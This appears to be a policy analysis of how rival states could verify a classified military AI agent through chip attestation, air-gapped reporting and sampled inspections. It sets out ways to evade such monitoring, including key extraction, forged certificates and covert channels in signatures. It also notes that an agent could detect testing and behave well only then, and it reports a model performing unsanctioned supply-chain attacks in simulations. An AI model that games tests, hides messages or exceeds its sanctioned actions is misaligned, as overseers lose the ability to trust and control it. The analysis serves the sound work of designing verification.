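All of this evidence describes systems that A chose to show. An undeclared agent would issue no receipts, and B would not know that any were missing. Gloria Z, writing as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the difference between attesting one deployment and monitoring a whole chip "the gaping hole in this plan". A second protected virtual machine on the same server could run a different model, and neither machine could report on the other.

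Even if one virtual machine has all of a server's GPUs, as NVIDIA requires, A could run two agents on them at different times. After the tested agent answered B's morning challenge, A could shut it down, give the GPUs to another agent, and switch back in the evening.

Gloria Z roughly estimates how much computation a small gap could hide. In a data centre with 10,000 accelerators that each perform 10^15 operations a second, 1% of the capacity is 10^17 operations a second. At that rate, it takes 10^7 seconds, or a little over 100 days, to reach 10^24 operations, the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by MIRI.

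A military substitution could need far less computation. A typical model performs about two operations per weight for each token, so A's agent needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token. If a decision takes 1,000 tokens, 10,000 decisions a day require 2 × 10^19 operations. Over 100 days, that totals 2 × 10^21 operations, one five-hundredth of the threshold. One server with eight chips could do this work with capacity to spare, and it would add 1.6% to the 512 chips that A declared. B may care about a single decision, which would take one chip a few seconds.

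### Accounting for every job

Baker and colleagues suggest ways to close the gap within a known data centre. System software on every chip would sign a certificate for each job, stating which model, data and code the chip used. A could withhold the certificate for a forbidden job, so they also suggest several ways to detect a missing one.

The simplest way to detect missing certificates is a counter. Each chip would store a count of the certificates it had issued, which could only go up, for instance by burning fuses that nobody can restore. B would send a nonce and receive the signed count. If a chip had issued 4,112 certificates and A handed over 4,110, B would know that two were missing. Alternatively, the chip could keep the certificates in its memory for as long as it had power. B would give the chip a password at start-up and ask for it later, to check that the power had never gone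 off. This would work badly for A's servers, which restart for patches.

Another remedy is for B to account for all of the chips' computing time. A's 512 accelerators have 368,640 chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If A's certificates covered only 365,000, the missing 3,640 would be enough to keep five chips busy all month. This works best when the chips run almost continuously, as they do when training a large model. A military agent may sit idle for most of the day, and B could not tell idle hours from hidden work unless the chips certified their idle time as well. A could also fit extra work into the same hours by running the chips faster than their declared speed.

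Under offline licensing, a chip would lose some of its functions unless it regularly received confirmation that B had its certificates. This could also disable chips at a secret site if they had the mechanism built in. B could then shut down a military system by withholding its confirmation, as it could with a shared key to the weights. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which a few of A's own chips grant the licences while B monitors their communications, which would let B see every licence without being able to refuse any.

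A could also add chips that lack the certificate software and run unrecorded work on them. To prevent this, compliant chips could require proof from every other chip in the cluster, or the main processor could list every chip in the cluster in each certificate. A might also try to remove the software from a compliant chip temporarily, but a second counter could record every clock cycle in which the chip ran without approved software.

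These remedies would require new features in the accelerators and the processors that control them, and B would have to trust those features. Tapping the network cables or re-running recorded work could provide some evidence from outside the chips. None of these methods would reveal an older server without the new features in a building that B does not know about.

### Behaviour that the test did not cover

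If every server reports the right hash and B is certain that A runs nothing else, then B knows that the servers loaded the configuration that received result R on test T. How well R predicts the agent's behavior on other inputs depends on how well T represents those inputs.

Suppose the agent made no serious error in 3,000 randomly chosen test cases. By the same calculation used to compare two software versions, it could still make almost one serious error per thousand similar cases, or almost ten a day if it makes 10,000 decisions a day. In a crisis, the agent may receive reports unlike any in the test, and the calculation does not apply to those.

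Even the same input can lead to different decisions, because the agent picks its words partly at random. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* notes that its records show that a particular outcome came with a particular attested state, but not that the model would always produce that outcome. For example, B may have seen the agent refer a case to an officer nine times, but not the tenth attempt, in which the agent settles the case alone.

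The agent may also be able to detect that it is being tested, for instance because its "send" tool reaches a mock mailbox instead of a command network. The manifest has to allow the tool's address to differ between testing and deployment, and a model that detects the difference could behave well only during tests.

A good result also doesn't guarantee that the test measured the right things. Baker and colleagues point out that a model can score below an agreed limit on a risk even though the limit doesn't address the danger that worried the two states. New tests can also reveal new problems. In September, UK AISI reported that during simulations in a new evaluation, GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which are attacks through software that others rely on. A model's hash stays the same even when an evaluation like this changes what testers know about the model.

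A and B could prepare for this by keeping a sealed, encrypted copy of the tested configuration at the test site. When B's specialists devised a new test, they could run it on the copy within days, without access to the classified data centre. If the agent failed, both states would know from the matching hashes that all 64 servers had the same fault.

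## Whether a rival can trust the chip that signs

B receives the matching hashes in reports that a processor has signed. If A could forge such a signature, it could send B the expected hashes while the 64 servers ran a different agent. A could do this with help from the company that certifies the processor's key, or by extracting the key from a processor in its own data centre.

### Where the certificates end

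Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, trace the signature on a report from Intel's TDX back to its source:

1. A small protected program from Intel creates the attestation key on the server.
2. Another protected program from Intel checks the first one and vouches for the attestation key with a certification key. The processor derives this certification key from values specific to that processor and its firmware version.
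3. Intel's certification service issues a certificate for the certification key.
4. B checks the certificate against Intel's main public key.

AMD's processors derive their attestation key from a root secret in the chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that the processor hashes this secret repeatedly, but fewer times for newer firmware. In simplified form, version 10 gets the secret after 245 hashes and version 11 after 244. Version 11 can compute version 10's value by hashing once more, but version 10 cannot undo a hash to get version 11's. An attacker who breaks into old firmware should therefore be unable to sign as the new version. AMD certifies the key for each version through a certificate chain that ends at AMD's main key.

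NVIDIA has a separate chain for its GPUs, so B's confidence in one of A's servers could depend on two American companies. No higher authority vouches for either company's main key.

Suppose A's government ordered a chip maker to certify a key that A had created on an ordinary computer. The false certificate would name one of the 64 declared processors. When B sent its nonce, the ordinary computer would write and sign a report containing the expected measurement, the manifest's hash and the nonce. The report would pass all of B's checks, although no processor had measured anything.

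If B had recorded each server's public key before installation, it would notice a newly certified false key, but not the use of a copy of the real private key. According to *TEE Anchor*, the maker knows either the attestation key or the secret used to derive it. The attestation keys also change when the maker updates the firmware, so B would have to rely on the maker's certificates again after each update.

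A false key could also harm an honest prover. If the chip maker were under B's jurisdiction, B could forge a report showing that A had changed its agent. A would call the report a forgery, and other governments could not tell from the signature who was right.

### American chips and Chinese chips

If A and B are the United States and China, the risks depend on who made the chips and who owns the servers:

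| System under test | Verifier | What the verifier has to worry about | What the prover has to worry about |
|---|---|---|---|
| American system on American chips | China | Washington could make the chip maker certify false keys | China could exploit flaws it learns about while checking the chips |
| Chinese system on Chinese chips | United States | Beijing could do the same with a Chinese maker | The United States could exploit such flaws |
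| Chinese system on American chips | United States | China could extract keys from the chips in its own building | The chips could contain hidden functions, and Washington could have the maker forge a failing report |

China could study every published detail of an American processor and still not know whether its maker had certified an extra key. A public promise from the maker would not rule this out, since the US government could order it to keep the key's existence secret.

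The United States would face the same problem with Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues, citing work from 2024, list Huawei among the AI chip designers that had implemented or announced some form of confidential computing. Even if Huawei's protections worked perfectly, American inspectors would still have to trust the body that certified the keys. They also couldn't rely on a lack of published attacks as evidence that a chip is secure, because outside researchers may not have examined it.

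American inspectors would trust the certificates more if the Chinese system ran on American chips. But the United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to China, and China would have good reason not to run a classified agent on its main rival's hardware.

Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors with headquarters in one country, and suggests spreading the trust by involving more keys. For example, a server could need signatures from both an American and a Chinese chip. Anyone forging a report would then need both makers' help or keys extracted from both chips. However, the second chip would have to measure for itself what the server loaded, because if it only signed what the first chip sent, it would sign false measurements too.

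### Chips in the prover's own building

Whoever runs the chip may not need the chip maker's help to fake an attestation. In 2025, researchers with physical access to current server processors extracted the processors' signing keys using equipment that cost under $1,000. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running the GPU's work outside the protected environment.

The affected Intel processors include the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the newer Xeon 6. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) still treats such physical attacks as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. According to *TEE Anchor*, a robust fix would require changes to the processor hardware, and waiting for one was unrealistic as of 2026. Shen and Qin also recovered the root secret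 of AMD's older EPYC Milan processors using only software, which lets an attacker forge reports for any firmware version.

The vendors' position makes sense for their usual customers. A cloud company that attacked its own servers would risk its reputation and future revenue, and Rezabek and colleagues assume that this risk would outweigh any gain. But A has no customers to lose, and a successful forgery could be worth far more to it than the equipment costs.

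A also has a different purpose from the attacker cloud customers fear, who wants to read their data in the server's memory. In A's data centre, the weights and prompts already belong to A. The attestation key is the one secret on the server that A isn't supposed to have, so A would gain most by stealing it.

B's list of the 64 declared processors would not prevent this, because A has all 64 in its building and could extract the key from each. Chip makers can withdraw a processor's certificate when they learn that its key has been stolen, but A would not tell them.

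### Baker and colleagues' assessment of chip security

Baker and colleagues judge that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. They found several cases of individual researchers with little money defeating leading companies' protections. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel TPM that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.

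Part of the problem is that chip companies rarely ask leading outside specialists to attack their products. When Baker and colleagues wrote their paper in 2025, NVIDIA paid no rewards for reported flaws. Companies that did pay seldom offered more than $100,000, even for the most serious hardware flaws. A state could easily pay more for the same discovery and keep it secret.

One expert also said that it was very difficult to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security. Several experts recommended a hardware security module, a part of the chip that does only security work and is therefore simpler to protect. NVIDIA's GPUs instead use a processor that also does other work. But a separate module would not guarantee security. Another expert said that researchers had broken every such module they had obtained.

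Some evidence suggests that companies can improve the security of their devices. In the early and mid-2010s, users often bypassed secure boot on their iPhones. Publicly known methods for doing this now work only on phones that haven't had a system update in several years.

Makers can fix some firmware flaws with updates, but they typically cannot repair the circuits or read-only start-up code of a finished chip. Baker and colleagues give an example of what replacing flawed chips could cost. Four million accelerators, roughly the number that NVIDIA shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. NVIDIA's sales have grown rapidly since then.

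At the same price, A's 512 accelerators would cost about $15 million to replace, not counting the processors that control them. A state could afford this for an important military system. Finding a replacement that both states trusted would be harder. Baker and colleagues also allow that existing protections might prove secure enough, or that states could replace their chips gradually while relying on other forms of verification.

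### Proof of where a machine stands

Someone who cannot reach a server cannot carry out a physical attack on it. Rezabek and colleagues therefore have the server prove that it stands in a particular company's data centre. In outline, it works like this:

1. The company certifies the TPM in each of its machines.
2. Software in the protected virtual machine collects signed measurements from both the processor and the TPM.
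3. The verifier checks that the two sets of measurements match and came from the same machine.

An attacker could not pass attestation by combining a processor report from a machine at home with a TPM report from a guarded data centre. Rezabek and colleagues proved in a mathematical model that this protection holds even if the attacker controls all of the machine's ordinary software. They built a working version of the scheme on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX. AMD's processors lack the run-time measurements that the scheme needs.

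The scheme assumes that the data centre is a trusted, disinterested third party. If A issued the certificates, they would prove only that the servers are in A's building, where A could carry out the physical attacks. A and B could put a civilian system in a neutral country's data centre. A would be much less willing to put a classified agent there, because the neutral country's staff could use the same attacks to read its memory.

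*TEE Anchor* gets a similar result without a TPM. An organisation signs the unique identifier of each of its processors, and the verifier looks for the same identifier in the attestation evidence. The extra check takes about five milliseconds and works for Intel, AMD and Arm designs. Intel offers its own version, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its processors. AMD offers cloud companies a signing key that also identifies the company.

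An endorsement from A alone would not reassure B, but a joint body of A and B could use the method to register the 64 processors before A installed them. The processors' identifiers stay the same when firmware updates change the attestation keys, so the list of registered processors would remain valid. The joint body could also remove a suspect processor from the list without waiting for its maker. A could still extract the keys from the registered processors.

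The Proof of Cloud Alliance is closer to the situation of two rivals, because its members do not have to trust each other. *TEE Anchor* describes how the members, several independent organisations, keep a joint register of processors and their locations. Members may visit a machine in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags to it, and a majority has to approve each new entry. If two rival states were the only members, either could block an entry.

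A visit shows only where the processor was that day, and B's people may not enter the classified data centre at all. A and B could instead seal the servers in tamper-evident cases before installation. B could later choose a few servers at random, and A would switch them off, remove any disks with secret data and bring the servers out for inspection. B would have to be confident that A could not open a case and restore the seal. A could also refuse to release a server during a crisis, when B would most want to inspect it.

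### Open designs, dismantled chips and supervised factories

Seals and registers do not help if the chip was untrustworthy when it arrived. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with using TEEs in AI governance is that hardware is hard to audit. One response is to publish the design of the part that holds the keys and signs the reports. OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square produce open designs for security chips, and some open designs are used in commercial products such as Chromebooks.

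Experts from both states could study an open design and agree on changes. B could still rely on it only if the factory built the chip exactly as published and the open part controlled what the rest of the processor does. Baker and colleagues warn that the open part could otherwise be a decoy, while secret circuits elsewhere did the real work. The processor around it would also need inspection, since it runs the software and protects the memory.

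Inspectors can check what the factory built by taking finished chips apart. They remove a chip's layers one at a time, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, and compare the images with the declared layout. They then use the layout to check whether the circuits match the design. They also need to read the permanently stored start-up code, because malicious code there could hide from any software check. Finally, they have to search the declared design itself for back doors.

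A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so a full examination could take a long time. Baker and colleagues suggest giving many identical chips to separate teams, each of which would go straight to one layer. Inspectors could instead examine only the security module. Both methods would save time, but the first would destroy more chips and the second would leave most of the processor unexamined.

Dismantling a random sample of chips works well against a change to the whole production run, since a single chip could reveal it, but poorly against a few altered chips. Suppose A bought 512 accelerators, of which eight, enough to fill one server, had a back door. A random sample of 30 would have a little under a 40% chance of including at least one of the eight. For a 95% chance, inspectors would have to destroy about 160, nearly a third of the batch. The inspectors must also choose the sample themselves,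 and A must be unable to swap the remaining chips afterwards.

Dismantling a chip also would not show whether someone had copied its key at the factory. Copying a key leaves no trace in the circuits, so the chip could still match its design perfectly.

Jointly supervised manufacture could deal with this. Each chip would create its own private key while inspectors from both states watched, and only the public key would leave the chip. Both states would record the public key, so B would know it belonged to that chip without relying on the maker's certificate. Gloria Z also mentions physically unclonable functions, circuits that derive a key from tiny accidental differences between chips, so nobody at the factory would have to write a key into the chip.

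The inspectors would also have to limit the maker's power to sign firmware updates, because a maker that could update the firmware alone could send a version that reported false measurements. A and B could require that both states sign every update, but either could then block an urgent repair. Baker and colleagues point out that an untrusted designer could misstate a chip's speed, which could help A hide extra work. Comparing new chips with familiar ones would give an approximate check of the stated speed.

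Gloria Z objects that giving an auditor access to a factory only moves the trust from the vendor to the auditor. This is less of a problem between A and B, since each could send its own people. But the chip maker would have to open its factory and some of its most valuable secrets to a foreign state. Access also wouldn't help with chips made before the agreement, including those already in A's 64 servers.

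### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Even if the chip is perfectly built, a rival can trust its reports only if the mathematics behind its signature is secure. Anyone can read the public key in the chip's certificate. If someone could calculate the private key from the public key, they could forge reports without touching the chip.

On 2 December 2026, American security agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not name a broken algorithm (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The centre also declined to name the algorithms.

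Elliptic-curve signatures, which use calculations with points on a mathematical curve, have come under suspicion. The US National Security Agency (NSA) asked operators to look for systems that use curves other than P-384 and P-521. That includes systems using P-256, a smaller and very widely used curve. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384, so the agency might have made the same request without any new attack.

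Google has since announced, in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), that on 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys. It does not explain why it singles out this curve. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, takes the decision as a sign that P-256 is now weaker than RSA-2048, a common signature method of a different type, but does not estimate what an attack would cost.

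The effect on attestation depends on the chip. AMD's SEV-SNP reports are signed with P-384, which the NSA still accepts as a temporary solution. Intel's TDX reports have used P-256, so they would be at risk if Valsorda is right. According to Garrett, most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and RSA-2048. The NSA still allows RSA-2048 in some older systems. RSA-2048 is much slower than P-256, but this would hardly matter for a server that signs only a few reports a day.

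Britain's cyber agency does not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery and describes it as a matter for national security. This gives B little reassurance, because its opponent is a state. A would probably still find it cheaper to physically extract the keys from its own servers. Garrett estimates that getting a key out of a TPM costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most.

A mathematical attack would be much more useful against the chip maker's certification keys. An attacker who obtained one could certify false keys for any of the maker's chips without the company's help. China could then forge reports that appear to come from American chips, and the United States would lose the advantage of having the chip maker on its side.

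The planned replacement for signatures is ML-DSA, an American standard that should also resist quantum computers. The NSA has not changed its advice in response to Anthropic's recent research on the type of mathematics behind ML-DSA. A server may still be unable to switch, because its permanent start-up code checks the firmware with a fixed signature method and its attestation key may depend on circuits that support only certain methods. Hurst advises buyers to ask how a vendor would change the method that verifies a device's firmware, because the change may require replacing the board. An American executive order gives the government's most important systems until 2031 to adopt the new signatures, and an agreement between A and B could easily last longer than that.

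The hashes in the manifest are at less risk. The NSA's list, as Valsorda quotes it, contains methods for signatures and for agreeing on keys, but no hash functions. The signatures on the manifest and the test result may be vulnerable, however. If A and B used P-256 and someone later broke it, either state could forge the other's signature on a different manifest. They can prevent this by signing the same hashes again with a stronger method while both still accept the originals as genuine.

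## Attestation on air-gapped classified networks

Even if B trusts A's chips completely, the chips' reports still have to reach B. A's data centre is air-gapped, so no network connects it to B. A's secrecy laws also forbid its staff to share much of the reports' contents with a foreign state.

### Frontier models on classified networks in 2026

The United States has published more than most governments about the AI on its classified networks. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the War Department (as the US Defense Department now calls itself), announces deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 networks hold information classified up to secret, and Level 7 is for more restricted material (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). In September, a senior Pentagon official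 said that the department would also extend frontier models to its top-secret and special-access networks (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 2026).

Anthropic sued after the Pentagon declared it a risk to the military's supply chain, and the case has produced the clearest account of what a model's developer can still see. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that the government did not dispute about Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national-security users. Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before approving it. AIChief, a news site, reports,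 citing a company declaration, that a contractor manages the air-gapped system and that the Pentagon has to approve and install every change. The court found the Pentagon's decision unlawful in August, but an appeals court upheld a separate designation in September, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

OpenAI keeps more control. Its announcement, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), describes a cloud-only deployment in which the company runs and updates its own safety filters and involves staff with security clearances. The announcement does not explain how updates enter the classified network. An inspector would have to treat the filters as part of the configuration, because OpenAI could change them without changing the model.

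Whole models can be replaced quickly too. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who said that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work with Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers by September. The order to remove them dated from early March. If B's test takes several weeks, a replacement at that speed would leave B little time to benefit from the result.

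Governments elsewhere have disclosed much less. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) is a Chinese account of the American deployments based on official statements and press reports. Since even some members of Congress struggle to get full technical details, as the paper notes, a rival state should expect to see less than Congress does.

### The missing connection and the secret contents

In the ordinary exchange, the verifier sends a nonce and receives a signed report within seconds. An air gap affects each thing that normally travels over the network:

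| Normally sent over a network | What changes behind an air gap |
|---|---|
| Nonces | A courier brings them hours or days later, so A knows that a check is coming |
| The chip maker's certificates | A's staff download them elsewhere and carry them in, and the download can tell the maker which processors A owns |
| Lists of withdrawn keys | If a new list arrives once a month, a stolen key can keep passing for up to a month after its withdrawal |
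| Warnings about flawed firmware | A verifier inside the network may accept a version that outsiders already know how to attack |

Outdated lists and missed warnings cause trouble only if someone checks the reports inside the network. If A sends the reports out, B can check them in its own offices against the latest lists, but A then has to disclose what the reports contain.

From a full set of reports, B could learn how many servers A has, which processors they use and which security patches they lack. A cannot black out these details without invalidating the chip's signature.

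Over time, B could learn more. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that a series of attestations may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that outages may show how reliable a country's computing base is. If all 64 of A's servers answered every day for months and then only 50 answered during a crisis, B would learn that something had put 14 out of action. B could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

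Daley wants monitoring systems to have "filterability", meaning that evidence of compliance can be separated from other secrets and the inspected state can check what left the building. For A's agent, the filter could be a checking program inside the network that releases only "pass" or "fail", though B would then have to trust a program on A's hardware. Daley thinks no such filter has been proven to hold up against a state.

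### Hidden messages in signatures and timing

A may use chips from B's country, and a doctored chip could hide secrets in a valid attestation report. Elliptic-curve signatures, which AMD's and Intel's processors use, normally need a new random number each time. The same message therefore has an enormous number of valid signatures, and a doctored chip could encode secrets in which one it produces.

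Suppose the chip is designed to leak one byte of an encryption key. It first scrambles the byte with a secret code shared only with B's intelligence service. Then it signs the report repeatedly, with different random numbers, until the signature ends in the scrambled byte. This takes 256 attempts on average, which a fast processor can finish in well under a second. One round of 64 reports could carry 64 bytes, enough for two 256-bit keys. A would see only valid signatures with random-looking endings.

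The American mathematician Gustavus Simmons discovered channels of this kind in the late 1970s while studying an arms control plan. The plan would have let the Soviet Union count the missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Ten hidden bits can identify one silo in 1,000, so a few bits in each signed message could have revealed where the missiles were.

Some signature methods, such as one older form of RSA, cannot carry a hidden message because each input has exactly one valid signature for a given key. But ML-DSA, the planned replacement for today's signatures, normally uses fresh random numbers, so switching to it could make hidden messages possible again.

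A doctored chip could also send a message through the timing of its replies, for instance by replying after 40 milliseconds for a 0 and after 50 for a 1. A can block this by collecting all the replies and releasing them together at a fixed time.

Nonces create a risk in the other direction, because B chooses them and A feeds them to its servers. A hidden function in the chip could react to a particular nonce by shutting the server down. To prevent this, A could combine B's number with a random number of its own and send the servers only the hash:

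n = H(n_B ‖ n_A)

B can't control the result, because A picks n_A afterwards. The result is still fresh, because nobody could have calculated it before B sent n_B.

Holding back the replies protects A but makes some of B's best checks ineffective. If B could challenge a server at a random moment and demand an answer within one second, A would have no time to bring back the tested agent, because a protected server needs about 36 seconds just to load the weights. If a courier takes three hours, A has enough time to load them 300 times.

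### Checking one's own machines offline

A has good reasons to attest its own servers even if no rival asks. Anand Kashyap, who heads the security company Fortanix, writes in a Federal News Network commentary that an air gap keeps out attackers on the internet but does not stop an administrator who logs in at the console. Attestation would give the official who approves a classified system a continuous signed record in addition to paperwork and occasional audits. Fortanix sells attestation technology. The software attack on AMD's Milan processors contradicts Kashyap's statement that nobody can forge an attestation report with software alone.

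An offline system for A's 64 servers could work like this:

1. Outside the air gap, A's security team collects the chip makers' certificates, the lists of withdrawn keys, the firmware warnings and the reference values from the manifest. The team signs and dates the bundle.
2. Staff scan the bundle for malicious software and carry it in on a disk.
3. A verification server inside the network checks the team's signature and the date.
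4. The verification server sends each agent server a nonce and checks the report that comes back.
5. If the report passes, a key server inside the network releases the key to the weights for a limited time.

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) gives similar advice for systems that run without a connection. These systems have to check and enforce the rules locally, and each approval should be a lease that expires unless fresh evidence renews it. A short lease limits how long an altered server can keep its key. But if renewal depends on a new bundle and the courier can't get through during a war, the lease could shut down an unaltered server. A would probably want an emergency override, which a dishonest officer could misuse.

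This system protects A from its own staff and from intruders. It does little for B, because A owns the verification server, its clock and the list of acceptable measurements.

### Ways to convince a rival

B has several ways to get evidence out of the data centre. All the methods in this table assume that A has not extracted the keys from its chips.

| Method | What A reveals | What else B has to trust |
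|---|---|---|
| Nonces and reports carried by hand | The full reports, with processor types, patch levels and the number of servers | That A did not swap the agent back while the nonce was on its way |
| A one-way link that brings nonces in, with reports carried out later | The same details, some weeks later | That the chips signed soon after each nonce arrived |
| A one-way link that sends reports out | The full reports and the time of each | A clock or counter in the chip, since no nonce can enter |
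| B's own device on site | "Pass" or "fail", unless the device has hidden functions | That A has not tampered with the device or connected it to other machines |
| Sealed reports opened later | Almost nothing at first, and old details after opening | That late evidence is still useful |
| Visits to sampled servers | The building's layout and anything else the inspectors notice | That the list of servers is complete and A had no time to restore them |

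Carrying evidence by hand is practical because the files are small. A 32-byte nonce is 64 characters in hexadecimal, so B could hand it over on a card. A processor report of about a kilobyte fits in a single printed QR code. A's security officers could inspect 64 sheets of paper before the sheets left the building, and would probably prefer that to inspecting a disk that might contain hidden files. The reports from the 512 GPUs and the event logs would need much more paper.

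A one-way link, also called a data diode, is often an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data physically cannot travel back. A would find an incoming link much easier to accept than an outgoing one, which could carry its secrets out. Two links in opposite directions would allow a live exchange but would also end the air gap.

With only an incoming link, B could send nonces at random moments and collect the signed reports at the end of the month. But a nonce proves only the earliest time the chip could have signed. A could save the nonces, run an altered agent for 29 days, then load the tested one on the thirtieth and have the chip sign all the reports. A TPM's reports include its clock reading, but the machine's owner can set that clock forward.

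A daily commitment would also establish the latest time at which the chips could have signed the reports. Each evening, A would hash the day's reports with a fresh salt and give B the 32-byte result. If B had sent a nonce that morning, B would know that the chips had signed the reports during the day. A could open the commitment months later, when the patch levels no longer had any military value. Even if someone had broken the chips' signature method by then, A couldn't replace the old reports without breaking the hash too.

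B would need to see only a sample of the daily reports. Suppose A ran an altered agent on 30 days of the year and could not produce good reports for those days. If B chose 12 days at random and A had to open the commitments for them, B would have about a 65% chance of picking at least one bad day. The agreement would have to treat a refusal to open a commitment as a failure.

Late discovery is the main weakness of sealed reports. Mittelsteadt (2021), in the policy brief *AI Verification*, quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who wanted verification to detect a serious violation early enough to deny the cheater any benefit. If B opens a report after a war, the evidence comes too late to meet that standard. But Mittelsteadt adds that verification can also discourage cheating if the cheater is unsure about getting caught, and sealed reports could have that effect.

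### Measuring equipment that both sides have to trust

B could install a device in A's data centre that challenges the servers at random moments, requires quick answers and shows the result as a green or red light. A would worry that the device was recording secrets, while B would worry that A's staff might tamper with it during the months when nobody from B was there.

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. A radiation detector can confirm that a sealed container holds weapons plutonium, but its full readings could reveal how the weapon works. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on detectors with an information barrier. The barrier is a set of electronics and procedures that keeps the readings inside the equipment and shows inspectors only whether the object meets an agreed description. Britain and Norway later developed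 such a barrier together.

The two sides in a nuclear inspection have to agree on who supplies the equipment. If the host supplies it, the inspectors may suspect that it shows a green light no matter what is in the container. If the inspectors supply it, the host may suspect that it contains a hidden memory or transmitter. The host will usually not let a device leave after it has measured something secret, so the inspectors can't take it home to check it for tampering.

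Random selection helps with this. A could supply ten identical devices. B would pick one at random for the data centre and take the other nine home to dismantle, before any of them had measured a secret. If A had doctored only one device, there would be a 90% chance that B took it home. If A had doctored all ten, B would have nine chances to find the change. The method also works if B supplies the devices and A chooses.

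Simple electronics also help. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an information barrier using the type of processor in the Apple II, a home computer from the 1970s. Inspectors can examine such a chip thoroughly, and its designers had no reason to plan for a future arms inspection. The processor would be slow at checking modern signatures, but a verifier's device could record when each answer arrived and check the signature afterwards.

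An information barrier would do less for B than for a nuclear inspector. Plutonium gives off radiation that a host can't easily imitate, but a device in A's data centre would read digital messages, and its light would stay green for a false report if A had extracted the signing keys. A could also connect the device to 64 servers running the tested agent and do the real work in another room, so B would need to see the cables or seal them.

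The device would also need new reference values whenever A patched its servers. Each delivery would give B a chance to send in a hidden command and A a chance to alter what the device accepts. Requiring both states to sign every update would risk deadlock, as it does for chip firmware.

### Visits to a sample of servers

B might want inspectors to check some of the servers themselves. Suppose four of A's 64 servers run something else, and the inspectors choose 10 at random. That leaves 54 unchecked. The inspectors miss the cheating only if all four altered servers are among those 54. The chance of this is

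(54 × 53 × 52 × 51) / (64 × 63 × 62 × 61) ≈ 0.50

so they have about a 50% chance of finding at least one. If they check 32 servers, the numbers on the top line become 32 × 31 × 30 × 29, and the chance of missing all four falls to about 6%.

| Altered servers out of 64 | Chance of finding at least one in 10 checks | Chance of finding at least one in 32 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 94% |
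| 16 | 96% | Over 99.9% |

A single altered server may be enough for a small number of important decisions, so B might have to check all 64.

The figures hold only if the list of servers is complete and A has no time to restore them before the visit. An undeclared sixty-fifth server cannot be sampled. If A learns of the visit a day ahead, it can reload the tested agent on all 64 servers, and the inspectors will find nothing however many they check. To make this harder, the agreement could require A, within minutes of B's request, to hand over a commitment to fresh reports from every server. The restart counts in the TPM reports would also show which servers had restarted recently, although A could say it had been installing patches.

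During the visit, A's staff could cover other equipment and lead the inspectors to the chosen racks by an agreed route. The inspectors would supply a nonce and watch the server produce its report. They would still learn roughly how large the room was, how A cooled it and how many guards it had.

If the same four servers stayed altered and each visit included 10 new random checks, three visits would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of them, and seven visits about 99%. Daley recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over the same two numbers in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. The two governments also disagreed about procedures, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. In Daley's view, both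 numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. B can calculate how much an extra visit would raise the chance of detection, but A would still have to judge how much spying to tolerate in return.

### Patches and outages

On 17 November 2026, an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified information went offline. The agency blamed "scheduled routine maintenance" and said that its most important capabilities kept working (Toropin and Tucker, 2026, *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press). AI had helped to find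 those flaws. Former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of such failures (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

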